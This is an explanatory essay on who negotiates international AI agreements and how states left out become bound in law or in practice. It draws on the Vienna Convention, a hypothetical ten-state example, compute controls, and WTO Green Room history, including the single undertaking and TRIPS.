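# Who is invited to negotiate international AI agreements, and how states that were not invited become bound

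## Drafting a rule, accepting it and being bound by it

A few governments often write an international agreement that many more then live under, and this pattern extended to artificial intelligence (AI) in autumn 2026. During a state visit in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House now prefers to call "super intelligence", and to open a channel for incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A few days earlier, the leaders of 20 other countries and the president of the European Commission had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It asks for much wider oversight of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Most of the world's governments took part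 in neither. Who gets to write the rules for AI, and how could rules written by a few governments come to bind the rest? The World Trade Organization (WTO) offers a long record to learn from, because small meetings there have for decades settled texts that bind all its members.

### From agenda to entry into force

Most of the legal vocabulary comes from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which covers agreements from the drafting of the text onwards. Much is decided in two earlier stages that the Convention does not cover.

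The first is the agenda. Somebody decides to hold a negotiation and what it will be about, and the terms they choose already favor some outcomes over others. The US-China channel is for "incidents", and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count. An opinion column in an Indian newspaper, The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), urged India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" now, before the two powers settle the meanings between themselves and present them to everyone else as fact. Definitions aren't rules, but a state that joins after they are set will find much of the argument already decided.

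The convention defines a "negotiating State" as one that took part in drawing up and adopting a treaty's text. Nothing in the convention entitles a state to be invited to negotiate a new treaty.

During drafting, the invited governments negotiate the wording. A text is easiest to change at this stage, when a delegation can propose a phrase or withhold its agreement until the others drop one. Adoption ends the bargaining. By default, all the states that took part in drawing up the text must consent to its adoption. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. A large conference can therefore adopt a text over a state's objections, though that state does not have to join the agreement. The negotiators also authenticate the text, which fixes one version as definitive and so settles the wording when two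 sides describe the same deal differently. For example, the White House said that the American and Chinese governments had agreed to say "super intelligence", while the Chinese state news agency's account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence".

Until the text is adopted, the states negotiating it can still change it. After adoption, every state, including those that drafted it, can only accept or refuse it.

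A state usually accepts a treaty in two steps. Its government signs, and later it ratifies, which formally commits the state to the other parties. In many countries parliament votes between the two steps. Under some treaties, signature alone commits the state. Where ratification is still to come, a state that has signed need not yet carry out the treaty, but it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it has made clear that it will not join. The treaty binds the states that have consented to it from the date it enters into force. Drafters can set any condition for entry into force. If they set none, the treaty takes effect only when every negotiating state has consented, so any one of them can delay it. Multilateral treaties therefore tend to require only a set number of ratifications.

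The one way a state can adjust a treaty whose text is closed is to attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies certain provisions as they apply to that state. However, the drafters can forbid reservations. And if only a few states negotiated the treaty, and each consented on the understanding that all parties would apply it in full, a reservation needs the acceptance of every party. A state that joins such a treaty later therefore has very little room to adjust it.

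International law gives a state the right to take part in negotiating amendments to a treaty it has joined, but no such right when the treaty is first written. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, the parties must notify every state that has consented to it of any proposal to amend it for all parties, and each of those states has a right to take part in the decision and the negotiation. An amendment does not bind a party that declines it.

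### Ten invented states

In a hypothetical group of ten states, A to J, the first seven belong to an organisation whose founding treaty makes a text binding on all members if no member formally objects to it at a full meeting. A, B and C write a rule that nobody may sell or use an AI model above a certain level of capability until an independent laboratory has tested it. These three are the *inner group*, the few governments invited to the meeting where negotiators draft or settle a text.

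D, E, F and G see the rule on Monday. None of them objects at the full meeting on Wednesday, and the rule binds all seven members. D to G are *outside members*, meaning that they belong to the organisation and the text will bind them, but they were not in the inner group. Any of them could have objected on Wednesday and perhaps forced A, B and C to reopen the text. But D would have been objecting alone, after two days' reading, to something that three of its partners had already agreed among themselves.

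H is not a member. Two years later it wants its own laboratories to be able to certify models for the other seven, so it accepts the rule as it stands. That makes H a *late joiner*, a state that accepts an agreement after its terms are fixed. H has no guarantee of being allowed to join, because the states that write the text also set the conditions for joining. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may join a treaty this way (called "accession") only if the treaty allows it, the negotiating states agreed to allow it, or all the parties later agree to it.

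I and J never accept the rule. They are *non-parties*, which lawyers call third states, and the starting point in law is that a treaty creates no obligations for them without their consent. Their legal position is the same, but in practice the rule affects only I. A company in I sells AI models to customers in A and B, where no untested model may go on sale, so the company pays for the test. J sells no AI abroad.

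A state holds one of these positions in a particular agreement, and its position can change. Once H has joined, it would normally have a say in any amendment. C may be in the inner group on AI testing and an outside member on fisheries.

### Treaties, decisions and declarations

The ten-state rule took effect through an organisation's decision. A, B and C could have written a separate treaty or a declaration instead, and D's obligations would then be rather different.

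The convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs, whether its title is "memorandum", "framework" or anything else. Each state consents for itself by signature, ratification or accession, and a state that does none of these does not become a party.

When D joined the organisation, it consented in advance to how later decisions would be made, because it accepted the founding treaty and the decision procedure that came with it. If the treaty makes decisions binding, a later decision can oblige D even though its parliament never voted on that rule. Many organisations can only make recommendations.

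The 20-country call is a declaration, a statement that governments sign but that creates no legal obligation. It calls on companies to adopt safety protocols with testing before release, on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on members of the United Nations to "explore" a new international institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the text is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify which technical thresholds would trigger action. Governments would have to negotiate all of that.

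The signatories' rank does not explain why the call is not a treaty. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can conclude a treaty for their country without showing credentials, and every national leader who signed the call at its launch held one of those offices. They could have made a treaty that afternoon, but instead they wrote a list of things they would like themselves and others to do.

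Some texts are much harder to classify as binding or non-binding. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that works on codifying international law, is considering how to tell a treaty from a non-binding agreement. According to International Law Commission (2025), its special rapporteur Mathias Forteau proposed six draft conclusions, which the Commission had no time to debate in plenary that year because its session had been cut short. A concept note by AALCO, the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization, lists legal bindingness and the "express indication of intent" among the matters those six covered. In June 2026 the Commission's drafting committee put forward five draft conclusions for provisional adoption, as Fife (2026) told the Commission in presenting them. The criteria are therefore not yet settled, but governments that want no doubt about an AI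 text can state in it whether it is binding.

### Bound in law, bound in practice

The word "bound" has two meanings that are easily confused. A state is bound in law when it has an obligation that other states can hold it to. It is bound in practice when it has no such obligation but still has no workable alternative to complying. D is bound in law, while the company in I, and to some extent I's government, is bound in practice.

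A declaration can also bind in practice if refusing it carries a penalty. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a statement that heads of state and government and AI leaders had signed, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The Paris Call would remain a declaration, but if enough large markets adopted Macron's condition, refusing the principles would mean losing access to their customers.

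The law of treaties gives little help to a state in that position. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a threat or use of force in violation of the United Nations Charter brought it about. A state also has grounds to withdraw its consent if it was defrauded or its representative was bribed. The article on coercing a state mentions force but not markets, loans or supplies. On that wording, a state that signs to keep its exporters from losing their buyers has consented like any other.

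Being bound in practice seems to be a matter of degree, whereas a legal obligation either exists or doesn't. Governments adjust to their neighbours' rules all the time, so the term "bound in practice" would be too loose to be useful if it covered every case in which a state would lose something by refusing. Two fairly concrete questions help in any given case: how much would the state lose by refusing, and does it have another buyer or supplier? Having two sellers makes it harder for either to leave a customer with no choice, and the Tribune argues that competition between Washington and Beijing for markets may limit any collusion between them and give countries such as India some leverage.

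Conversely, a powerful state may be fully bound in law but suffer very little for breaking the rule. If a state seriously breaks a treaty, the other parties may suspend or end it, but that only hurts a state that wanted the treaty to continue.

### What compute is, and why rules might run through it

In the AI industry, "compute" means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run models, and the calculations those chips perform. To train a model, a developer feeds it vast amounts of text, images or other data and gradually adjusts its internal settings until its output improves. For a frontier model, this takes many chips working together for weeks or months. Running the model also takes compute for as long as anybody uses it. Each answer needs only a little, but this adds up over many users.

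Enforcing a rule about AI requires something to inspect or withhold, and most of what goes into AI is hard to control. A finished model is a set of files that a person can copy and send abroad, and research ideas travel even more easily. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that pass through factories and sellers and end up in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. A government can count them, ask who bought them and stop more from leaving the country through an export control, a national rule that forbids the sale of a good or service to certain foreign buyers or requires a licence for it. The owner of a data centre can also rent its chips to customers in other countries, and can end the rental.

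In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, compared computing capacity with the essential supplies that a country secures for a crisis. But she explained that nobody can store computing power like grain, because machines age, software changes and the system depends on energy, networks and people. She argued that Europe needs dependable access of its own so that others cannot narrow its choices. The same facts also benefit suppliers, because a buyer that has enough chips today will have to come back for more, and the supplier can attach new conditions each time.

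This pressure has limits. Chips that a country already has will keep working for years, and a developer that finds a more efficient method needs fewer of them. A rival supplier with looser conditions could remove the pressure altogether.

Suppose, though, that A, one of the ten states, makes nearly all the chips and will sell or rent them only to buyers who follow the testing rule. J, the non-party that sold no AI abroad and had not been affected by the rule, now wants to run a medical model in its hospitals on chips it would have to rent from A. J has signed nothing and has no legal obligation to follow the rule, but its health ministry will have to get the model tested or do without it.

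## How a small invited group drafts texts for the whole WTO

The ten-state example did not explain who chose A, B and C as the inner group. The WTO replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1995 and now has more than 160 members. Its inner group is usually chosen by the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, the organisation's staff in Geneva. The Director-General invites a limited number of delegations to settle the hard passages of a text, which then goes to the other members. Diplomats call such a meeting a *Green Room*, after the informal name of the Director-General's conference room, although it can take place anywhere.

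### Getting an invitation

Jones (2007), in *Regionalism and the Problem of Representation in the WTO*, wrote that a Green Room can also be called by the chairs of negotiating groups and the chair of the General Council, where all members meet between the big conferences. At a Ministerial Conference, the gathering of trade ministers that has to approve major agreements, the presiding minister often shares the job of calling one. In July 2004 the chair of the General Council called more than 20 ministers together. Khor (2005), in *Mood at WTO gloomy as "Ministerial Green Room" convenes*, reported that the Director-General, Pascal Lamy, convened ministers in November 2005, acting as chair of the committee that runs trade negotiations.

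Jones put the usual size of the invited group at between eight and 35 members. The WTO's website gives 20 to 40 delegations, according to *Exclusionary unrepresentative processes behind the MC12 outcome*, Mohamadieh's critical account of the 2022 Ministerial Conference.

No written criteria govern the invitations, so the host decides whom to invite. According to Madeley's *Decision Making Processes at the WTO* (2003), invitations go to members who have been vocal on the issue and to those whom the chair and the Secretariat expect to have an interest in it. Members with very small delegations are at a disadvantage because one delegate can't be vocal on many issues. Patel (2007), in *New Faces in the Green Room*, noted that Japan had twenty delegates in Geneva while Djibouti, Lesotho, Sierra Leone and Namibia had one each, and that the WTO held almost 400 formal and 500 informal meetings in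 2001.

A member that is not invited may also struggle to find out whom to complain to. The Ecologist's *Playing Dirty at the WTO* reports that delegates asked the Secretariat for invitations to a "mini-ministerial" in Mexico, a gathering of selected ministers outside the official process. The Secretariat referred them to the Mexican government, which said it was only providing the facilities. In 2022 Mohamadieh still could not establish whether the Director-General, her staff or the "facilitators" who steer particular subjects had drawn up the invitation lists.

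### From the chair's draft to the full membership

Delegates in a Green Room work mostly on the few passages holding up a draft, which the chair has often written. Before the 2003 conference in Cancún, Mexico, Carlos Pérez del Castillo, who chaired the General Council, issued a text "on his own responsibility". Several developing countries asked him to revise it, or at least to attach their positions as alternatives. He refused and sent it to Cancún unchanged. Madeley complained that members then had to bargain with the chair instead of with one another.

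A trade deal requires every government to let in some foreign goods that compete with its own producers. Negotiators prefer to make these concessions in private because they do not want lobbies at home to watch, as Jones (2015) pointed out in *Reconstructing the World Trade Organization for the 21st Century*. Private talks also let them link one issue to another and strike side deals before anybody has to defend them in public.

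Madeley's account of Cancún illustrates what then happens. Ministers were deadlocked over whether to open negotiations on four new subjects: investment, competition policy, government procurement and "trade facilitation", which is mostly about customs procedures. In the early hours of the final day the chair, Mexican foreign minister Luis Ernesto Derbez, called in nine ministers, from the United States, the European Union (EU), Mexico, Brazil, China, India, Malaysia, Kenya and South Africa. None of them changed position. Later that morning he brought together about 30 ministers and proposed to drop investment and competition and negotiate on the other two. Then he adjourned for more than an hour so that ministers could consult the countries they represented. The African Union, the least developed countries (LDCs) and the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) group met jointly and decided to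 keep to their mandate, which was to refuse negotiations on all four. Their representatives reported this to the Green Room. South Korea could not accept dropping any subject. Derbez declared that there was no consensus and ended the conference.

When a Green Room does agree, the text moves outward in what Jones's 2015 book calls "concentric circles". From the 1970s to the early 1990s, the Americans and the Europeans agreed first, followed by other rich countries, influential developing countries, the rest, and finally the General Council and the ministers. The last step requires consensus, so any member present can stop the text by formally objecting, as in the ten-state example.

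Nobody keeps official minutes of a Green Room. Outside members learn what happened from the chair, from an open meeting of all heads of delegation, or from somebody who was there. Madeley noted that chairs report their own "understanding" of members' positions, which goes into the next draft, and that the WTO appears to treat absent or silent members as having agreed. Time is also short. Kelsey reported in *Frustrations Mount As Draft WTO Text Produced In Hong Kong* that the small meetings at the December 2005 conference usually ran from late at night into the early hours, and that they produced the draft text with just over a day of the conference left.

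### From the Quad to the coalition coordinators

Green Room meetings used to be much smaller. During the Tokyo Round of GATT negotiations (1973–1979), they generally had fewer than eight participants, and the "Quad" of the United States, the EU, Japan and Canada dominated them. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 and led to the creation of the WTO, the regular participants also included Australia, Switzerland and a few other rich countries, some economies in transition from communism, and around a dozen developing countries such as Brazil, India and Egypt. By the WTO's first Ministerial Conference, in Singapore in 1996, the small consultations involved 34 of the 128 members.

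These extra seats did not settle the matter, because countries still left out now had more at stake. Under GATT, a developing country could stay out of particular agreements, but the WTO's founding package was a single undertaking, which members had to accept as a whole or not at all.

On 6 November 1999, a few weeks before the Seattle ministerial meeting, 11 developing countries complained in a letter, parts of which Khor (1999) published. The countries were Bolivia, Cuba, Djibouti, the Dominican Republic, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mauritius, Panama, Paraguay and Uganda. None of them is among the developing countries that Patel names as typical participants in the Uruguay Round. They objected that members heard too little about the meetings before or after they took place, and they wanted delegations to decide for themselves whether they had enough at stake to attend. If group size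 was the problem, they suggested, the WTO could hold several small meetings in turn. They accepted that "efficiency may suffer" but wrote that "arbitrary exclusion in discussion" was "not an option."

The US trade representative, Charlene Barshefsky, chaired the Seattle conference and convened restricted meetings of the Quad and selected other members to try to save a declaration. African ministers announced that they would not join a consensus on any text, and the conference failed to launch the planned new round of negotiations. Madeley counts the exclusion of developing countries among the chief reasons for the failure. But violent street protests also disrupted the talks, as a Hoover Institution essay recalled the following year, and Patel calls the conference "uniquely ill-managed".

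After Seattle the organisers started to invite some countries as *coalition coordinators*, which speak for a group of members. Until then, developing countries in a Green Room had spoken only for themselves. At the 2001 conference in Doha, Qatar, which launched the Doha Round of negotiations, Kenya attended the key small meetings as coordinator of the ACP group and Tanzania as coordinator of the LDCs. In Hong Kong in 2005, where the organisers renamed the Green Room the "Chairman's Consultative Group", five coordinators took part: Egypt for the African Group, Mauritius for the ACP, Zambia for the LDCs, Brazil for the G-20 (a WTO coalition on agriculture, unrelated to the G20 summits) and Indonesia for the G-33, which wanted to shield vulnerable farmers from imports. Before a later conference in Geneva, Lamy spoke of a "Ministerial Consultative Group". According to Our World Is Not for Sale's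 *Concerns on process and on 'real trade flows' on eve of Ministerial*, people were still wondering what the uninvited ministers would do at the conference.

By the time of the Hong Kong conference, much of the bargaining had moved into smaller meetings. From July 2004 the United States, the EU, India, Brazil, Japan and Australia met as the G-6, and the first four also met as the G-4. Brazil and India had in effect replaced Japan and Canada in the core group. The coordinators of the African, ACP and LDC groups belonged to neither the G-6 nor the G-4.

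### Why the poorest groups got seats

Patel wanted to explain why the Green Room had opened up. The study uses interviews with delegates in Hong Kong and with Secretariat officials, WTO documents, trade newsletters, and World Bank national income figures. Its table of developing-country coalitions lists three formed before 1986, six during the Uruguay Round, ten in the WTO's early years up to 2001, and twelve between 2001 and 2007.

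These coalitions pooled scarce staff, so one country could follow agriculture and another services. A mission of three or four people in Geneva cost about $340,000 a year, and 33 developing countries that were WTO members or applicants had no permanent representative there in 2004. Coordinators also began to brief their groups after Green Room meetings, which for many delegations was the only way to find out what had happened.

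Economic growth can't fully explain why poor countries got seats. Patel calculated each coalition's share of world GDP from 1990 to 2005, using its December 2006 membership throughout. The shares of the G-20 and G-33 rose considerably, largely because China belongs to both. The shares of the African, ACP and LDC groups stayed flat, yet these groups also gained regular access. Patel attributes this access partly to how the coalitions organised themselves and partly to the Secretariat, which needed a manageable way to consult about 150 members.

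It's a good test, but GDP is not the only source of bargaining power in an organisation where any member can object. The number of developing countries in the system rose from 63 in 1986 to 106 (out of 144 members) in 2001, and in Seattle the African ministers had shown that they might refuse together. Perhaps the organisers let the poorest groups in because they feared another collapse. If so, the groups owed their seats more to the threat of refusal than to good coordination, although a group has to be organised before it can refuse as one. Patel concedes that the causes are hard to separate. The study also deliberately does not examine whether the agreements themselves became any better for these countries.

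### Holding a coordinator to its mandate

A member represented by a group coordinator depends on another government's competence and loyalty. Patel treats this as a principal-agent problem, meaning the difficulty of controlling somebody who acts on one's behalf. The African, ACP and LDC groups rotate the post, so they can replace a coordinator who does not represent them faithfully. Brazil always coordinates the G-20 and Indonesia the G-33, so the other members of those groups have less control over their coordinator. Sometimes a second member of a group is also in the room and can monitor the coordinator. Kenya, which belonged to both the African and the ACP groups, attended in Hong Kong because its minister was the facilitator on agriculture.

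However, members often rely on the coordinator's expertise and may hesitate to challenge it. Outsiders can also try to break up a coalition by offering one of its members aid or better market access. Walden Bello, who directed a campaigning organisation critical of the WTO, went further, writing of "intimidation, threat, and bribery" in his foreword to Focus on the Global South's *Power Politics in the WTO* (2003). The study rests on interviews with developing-country delegates to the Doha conference, so it is strong evidence of how they experienced the process but weaker evidence of what the other side did.

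Jones (2007) doubts that one country should bargain for another. The representative has to give up one thing to gain another, and if it bargains badly, the countries it represents can hardly claim compensation. The EU can negotiate as a single member because it has a common trade policy and can compensate those within it who lose out. To see whether other regions could do the same, Jones compared exports and tariffs within possible regional groups and found wide differences inside most of them. African countries broadly share an interest in agriculture, for example, but the flashpoint in Cancún was cotton, which matters to only some of them.

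### Which members are over-represented

*Green room politics and the WTO's crisis of representation* (Jones, 2009) describes meetings of up to 30 members that tend to favour large and high-income countries. Attendance at Doha fits this pattern, even though that conference was the first to admit coordinators. Patel counts 14 developing countries among the 23 members in the main small meetings, or 61%, when developing countries made up 74% of the membership. The accompanying list has 17 names, including Switzerland, so the share may have been nearer 70%. The EU's seat also covered all of its member countries, so more rich countries were represented than the number of seats suggests.

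Committee chairs also matter because they call meetings and write drafts. Jones (2015) counted 732 chair appointments between 1995 and 2011. Eleven WTO members received a third of them, led by New Zealand (38), Canada (27), Japan (26) and Hong Kong (23), while half of the members had one or none. Developing countries received 52% of the appointments, and Jones and Gai (2014) found that emerging markets tended to have the largest proportional representation in this group.

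But the United States had held only seven chairs, one fewer than Bangladesh, and China, which joined in 2001, had held six. Jones thinks large countries probably prefer to avoid a job that requires them to be neutral. Chairs can shape a negotiation, but the number of chairs a country has held is a poor guide to its power.

### The complaints of 2022

The Ministerial Conference in Geneva in June 2022 revived most of the old complaints. Mohamadieh, writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that has criticised WTO procedure since the 1990s, described small meetings on every major subject, including the conference's main declaration. The LDCs did not always have a representative in the talks on that declaration, and at least two small delegations that had asked to join meetings before the conference did not get in. Four countries had negotiated the text behind the decision on intellectual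 property. The United States and China alone then settled the most contentious part, the criteria for which countries could use the decision, while the rest of the group waited.

The organisers had extended the conference until 3 pm on 16 June. Negotiations continued through the night, and at about 4 am on 17 June the heads of all delegations met. That meeting and the closing ceremony together took no more than an hour, and no delegation spoke at either. Members had copies of four of the seven texts. Somebody read out the latest changes to the agreement on fisheries subsidies, but the wording was not shown on a screen. Under the WTO's rules of procedure, members should normally have proposals in writing 12 hours before the meeting that discusses them.

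Parts of this account come from unnamed participants, and its author clearly dislikes the process, but the timetable and the 12-hour rule are on record. When campaigners asked the Director-General about the number of small meetings, she blamed the war in Ukraine, because some governments did not want to sit in a room with certain others. That may explain why members could not all meet together, but not why a small delegation that asked to attend could not do so.

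Coordinators were supposed to make up for this, but Mohamadieh doubts that they could. One delegation cannot follow several simultaneous negotiations and report back on all of them in detail. A coordinator can also present only the group's position, so a member that disagrees with its group has nobody to speak for it.

### Efficiency, exclusion and influence

Defenders of the Green Room usually argue that there is no other way to draft a text. When the WTO had 136 members, the Hoover Institution's essay already considered putting them all in one room "too slow and unwieldy", and with more than 160 delegations it would be slower still. Jones's 2009 article also accepts that Green Rooms appear to be necessary in such a large organisation. The Hoover essay adds that a deal between the largest economies opens their markets to everybody else, because a member that lowers a tariff for one trading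 partner must generally lower it for all members. It nevertheless calls the WTO "blatantly undemocratic" in the way it under-represents poorer countries.

This defence justifies small meetings much better than it justifies letting the host choose who comes. In 1999, the 11 countries did not object to small meetings as long as interested delegations could attend. In 2002, 15 developing countries, five of which had signed the earlier letter, proposed that facilitators announce each meeting a few hours ahead and let any interested member join. According to Madeley, the EU and other developed countries blocked a decision on the developing countries' procedural proposals that year. Mohamadieh writes that small groups in United Nations negotiations are open to all parties.

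The WTO did try open groups in Cancún, but they made little progress. Any member could join the five working groups, which met for two days. Madeley saw little flexibility and no real negotiation in the agriculture group, and in the end Derbez turned to nine ministers in the middle of the night. Opening the groups to all members evidently did not make governments bargain, though one trial is weak evidence, particularly as many members already objected to the draft they were discussing.

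Being in the room does not guarantee influence either. For *Developing Country Coalitions in the WTO*, Deere Birkbeck and Harbourd (2011) interviewed negotiators in Geneva. Some from small states said they had negligible influence even over their own coalitions. Several said that the benefits of a common position were shared unevenly and that the LDCs did particularly badly. Many coalitions were also still weak at reporting back to their members. Sceptics said coalitions had reduced only the appearance of exclusion for the poorest countries.

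Cancún does not fully support the sceptics' view. The poorest countries' representatives in the Green Room kept to their mandate, and the negotiations they opposed did not begin. They had much less success with the wording. More than 70 developing countries had spoken against the new subjects in the open consultations, but the revised draft still took the opposite position, and a Caribbean minister asked, "Who does the drafting?" and "Who appointed them?"

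## Why WTO members outside the room are bound by the result

The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, signed in Marrakesh in 1994, sets out how members accept a text once it is written. Members outside the room are bound because their governments took those steps at some point. The agreement contains no answer to the question the Caribbean minister asked in Cancún about who had appointed the drafters.

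### Consent by not objecting

Article IX:1 keeps GATT's practice of deciding by consensus, and under a footnote to it, a text passes unless a member present at the meeting formally objects. No member has to state its agreement, so one that criticizes a text without formally objecting is treated as having agreed to it, and so is one whose only delegate was at another meeting.

If consensus fails, the same article provides for a vote. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority. Developing countries could win most such votes, but members almost never hold one, perhaps because outvoting a country achieves little if they need access to its market. Naidu (2026) reports in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* that Australia now describes voting as a lawful fallback that needs no change to the treaty.

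Naidu, of the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries in Geneva, compared the reform proposals that members and groups had put forward by mid-2026. All of these members and groups praise consensus, but several propose changes that would weaken it. Australia and the EU suggest a lighter standard for procedural matters. The EU and Switzerland also want a way to discount objections from a member that would have nothing to implement and whose interests the decision does not affect. The African, ACP and LDC groups and India want to keep the rule as it is. These are largely the countries that have complained for decades about small meetings, and it makes sense that they defend the one stage where market size does not formally count. Under Article X:2, an amendment to the consensus rule takes effect only if every member accepts it, so any member can block a change.

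Members are bound partly because they did not object at a conference, but their main obligations come from Article II:2 of the WTO's founding treaty, which makes the agreements in its first three annexes "binding on all Members". Those annexes cover goods, services, intellectual property, dispute settlement and regular reviews of each member's trade policy. A government accepts all of them with a single act of ratification, an arrangement known as the single undertaking. Article XVI requires each member to bring its laws into line with these agreements. It also forbids reservations to the founding treaty and allows reservations to the annexed agreements only where those agreements expressly provide for them. A member may withdraw on six months' notice, but only from the founding treaty and all of these annexed agreements together.

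For treaty text negotiated after 1995, Article X provides that most amendments changing members' rights and obligations take effect once two thirds of the members have accepted them, and then only for those members. Each of the others becomes bound when it accepts. An outside member that stays silent at a conference therefore allows a new text to go forward, but its parliament can usually still decline it. Article X also lets three quarters of the members decide that an amendment is so important that a member which fails to accept it in time can stay in the WTO only with the Ministerial Conference's consent. Members have never used this option.

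To close this gap in the Doha Round, ministers declared that the "conduct, conclusion and entry into force" of the results would form a single undertaking. Wolfe (2008), in *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO*, explains that "conduct" meant all subjects would move forward together, "conclusion" meant nothing would be agreed until everything was, and "entry into force" meant no part would apply to any member until it applied to all.

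### Opening by law, closing by power

Any member can object, yet governments accept packages they dislike. Richard Steinberg, a law professor and former lawyer for the US trade representative, gave the best-known explanation in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), which distinguishes two kinds of bargaining under the consensus rule.

In law-based bargaining, delegations treat each other as equals, each with a veto, as the rules provide. A text can pass only if it leaves nobody worse off, and the gains come out roughly even. In power-based bargaining, states use advantages from outside the rules, above all the size of their markets. The formal procedure is the same, but the result is lopsided and can leave some members worse off than before. Steinberg found that governments launched trade rounds through law-based bargaining and closed them through power-based bargaining, and binding law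 is made at the close.

The strongest members tolerate a rule that gives Djibouti the same veto as the United States partly because they learn from objections and complaints what each government will accept. This helps them draft a package that is just acceptable enough to pass. Steinberg calls the arrangement "organized hypocrisy" because it lets members profess equality while the more powerful ones shape the outcome.

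The more other countries sell in a government's market, the more power it gains by threatening to close it. According to Steinberg's *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (2009), the United States accounted for about 65% of GATT members' combined GDP in the agreement's early years. By 1973 its share had fallen below 40%, while that of the European Community, the EU's predecessor, had passed 20%. From then on the United States needed the Community's support, which is why the concentric circles of that period started with the two of them.

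### How the United States and Europe left GATT

Developing countries lost little by staying out of new agreements under GATT. The *most-favoured-nation* (MFN) rule required tariff cuts to go to all members, so exporters in developing countries benefited from whatever the big economies had negotiated with one another, while most developing countries kept their own tariffs.

In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community wanted new rules on services and intellectual property to cover every country, but a country could refuse those rules and keep its access to their markets. According to Steinberg's 2009 article, the two agreed in 1991 on a plan that the Americans at first called "the power play".

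They would sign a new treaty that included a copy of the old trade rules, called GATT 1994. Article II:4 of the WTO Agreement describes it as "legally distinct" from GATT 1947. They would then withdraw from GATT 1947, ending their promise of MFN treatment to its other members. Under the new treaty, they would promise MFN treatment only to countries that accepted all of its multilateral agreements.

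A hypothetical example shows why this worked. Suppose an exporting country values the old GATT at 10, the new package at 8, and trade without guaranteed access to the two largest markets at 3. While it can stay in the old GATT with everybody else, it refuses the package. Once the United States and Europe leave, it has to choose between the package and losing guaranteed access to their markets, so it signs. Nobody objects, and the conference reaches a consensus that leaves the country worse off than it was under the old GATT.

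Goldstein and Sykes (2025), in *The Perils of Institutional Rigidity*, give the same account of the exit, even though they mainly criticise the WTO for constraining powerful members too tightly. It seems well established that the manoeuvre took place and removed the option of refusing, but it is harder to say how much of the result it explains. A negotiator who recalled the talks in The Wilson Quarterly (2015) thought that their breadth gave all 116 participants a stake in success. Wolfe, who interviewed more than 50 senior officials and ambassadors in Geneva during the Doha Round, doubts that market size alone determines what members agree on. The phrase "single undertaking" had already appeared in the 1986 declaration that launched the Uruguay Round, and some participants traced it to an early quarrel with Brazil and India over services rather than to any plan for how the talks would end.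 The United States also settled for much less than the end to farm subsidies it had first demanded.

These accounts are largely compatible. Bargaining shaped the package, and many governments wanted something in it, but the exit from GATT 1947 meant that they could not accept that part without the rest.

The United States and the European Community would find it difficult to repeat their Uruguay Round tactic of leaving the GATT. In 2009 Steinberg pointed out that the European Community had preferential trade agreements with about 40 countries, and the United States had agreements with 15. These agreements contained their own most-favored-nation guarantees, so those partners would keep their access even if the United States and the European Community left the WTO. Developing countries had also learned to take a common position on many issues at once, which made it harder to win over one member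 of a coalition with a concession on a single product. The Doha Round never reached the closing stage, when, according to Steinberg's theory, power would have decided the outcome.

### What TRIPS required and what came in return

Outside members most resented one part of the 1994 package, the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which drug, software and entertainment companies had lobbied for. It obliges members to grant patents on both products and processes in almost every field of technology, and to protect them for at least 20 years from the application date. Members must also give rights holders, including foreign ones, effective ways to enforce their rights in court.

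TRIPS changed India's pharmaceutical industry. Under a 1970 law, Indian companies could patent a method of making a medicine, but nobody could patent the medicine itself. A manufacturer that found another way to make a foreign firm's drug could sell it legally, usually at a much lower price. TRIPS required India to allow patents on medicines themselves.

The deadlines depended on a country's income. Rich countries had until 1996. Developing countries had until 2000, plus five more years to introduce product patents in fields where they had none. The least developed countries originally had until 2006, but members have since extended that to 2034 in general and 2033 for medicines. Developing countries that used the longer period for medicines still had to accept patent applications from 1995 and keep them in a "mailbox" until they could examine them. India's parliament did not pass the necessary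 law, and the United States brought a complaint. India lost in 1997, lost again on appeal, and amended its patent act in 1999. It introduced product patents on medicines in 2005.

In return, developing countries received new rules on farm trade and a promise that rich countries would phase out their quotas on textiles and clothing over ten years. They also gained some protection from American pressure. Since 1974, a US law called Section 301 had allowed the president to impose trade sanctions on countries whose practices the US government judged unfair. The WTO's new dispute system would, in principle, replace that judgement with a neutral one.

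The Uruguay Round's textile agreement let importing countries keep quotas on 49% of the trade until the final day of the phase-out, 1 January 2005. *From Seattle to Doha* (Moon, 2003) describes how poor countries, led by India, wanted to reopen the Round's results before discussing anything new. They argued that they could not meet the obligations it had placed on them, from intellectual property to customs valuation.

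### The medicines declaration of 2001

Developing countries did not get TRIPS reversed, but at Doha in November 2001 they won a declaration on TRIPS and public health, which seems at first to count against Steinberg's argument. The African Group had pressed for it since the spring, during the AIDS epidemic, with support from Brazil, India and others. The United States was reluctant, but its position became awkward to defend after the anthrax attacks that autumn, when its own health secretary threatened to override a German company's patent on an antibiotic.

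The declaration confirmed that each member may decide for itself when to issue a *compulsory licence*, a government's permission to make a patented product without the owner's consent. It also gave the LDCs until 2016 to start protecting patents on medicines, the first extension for that sector. These were real gains for countries that feared a lawsuit or American sanctions if they used such licences.

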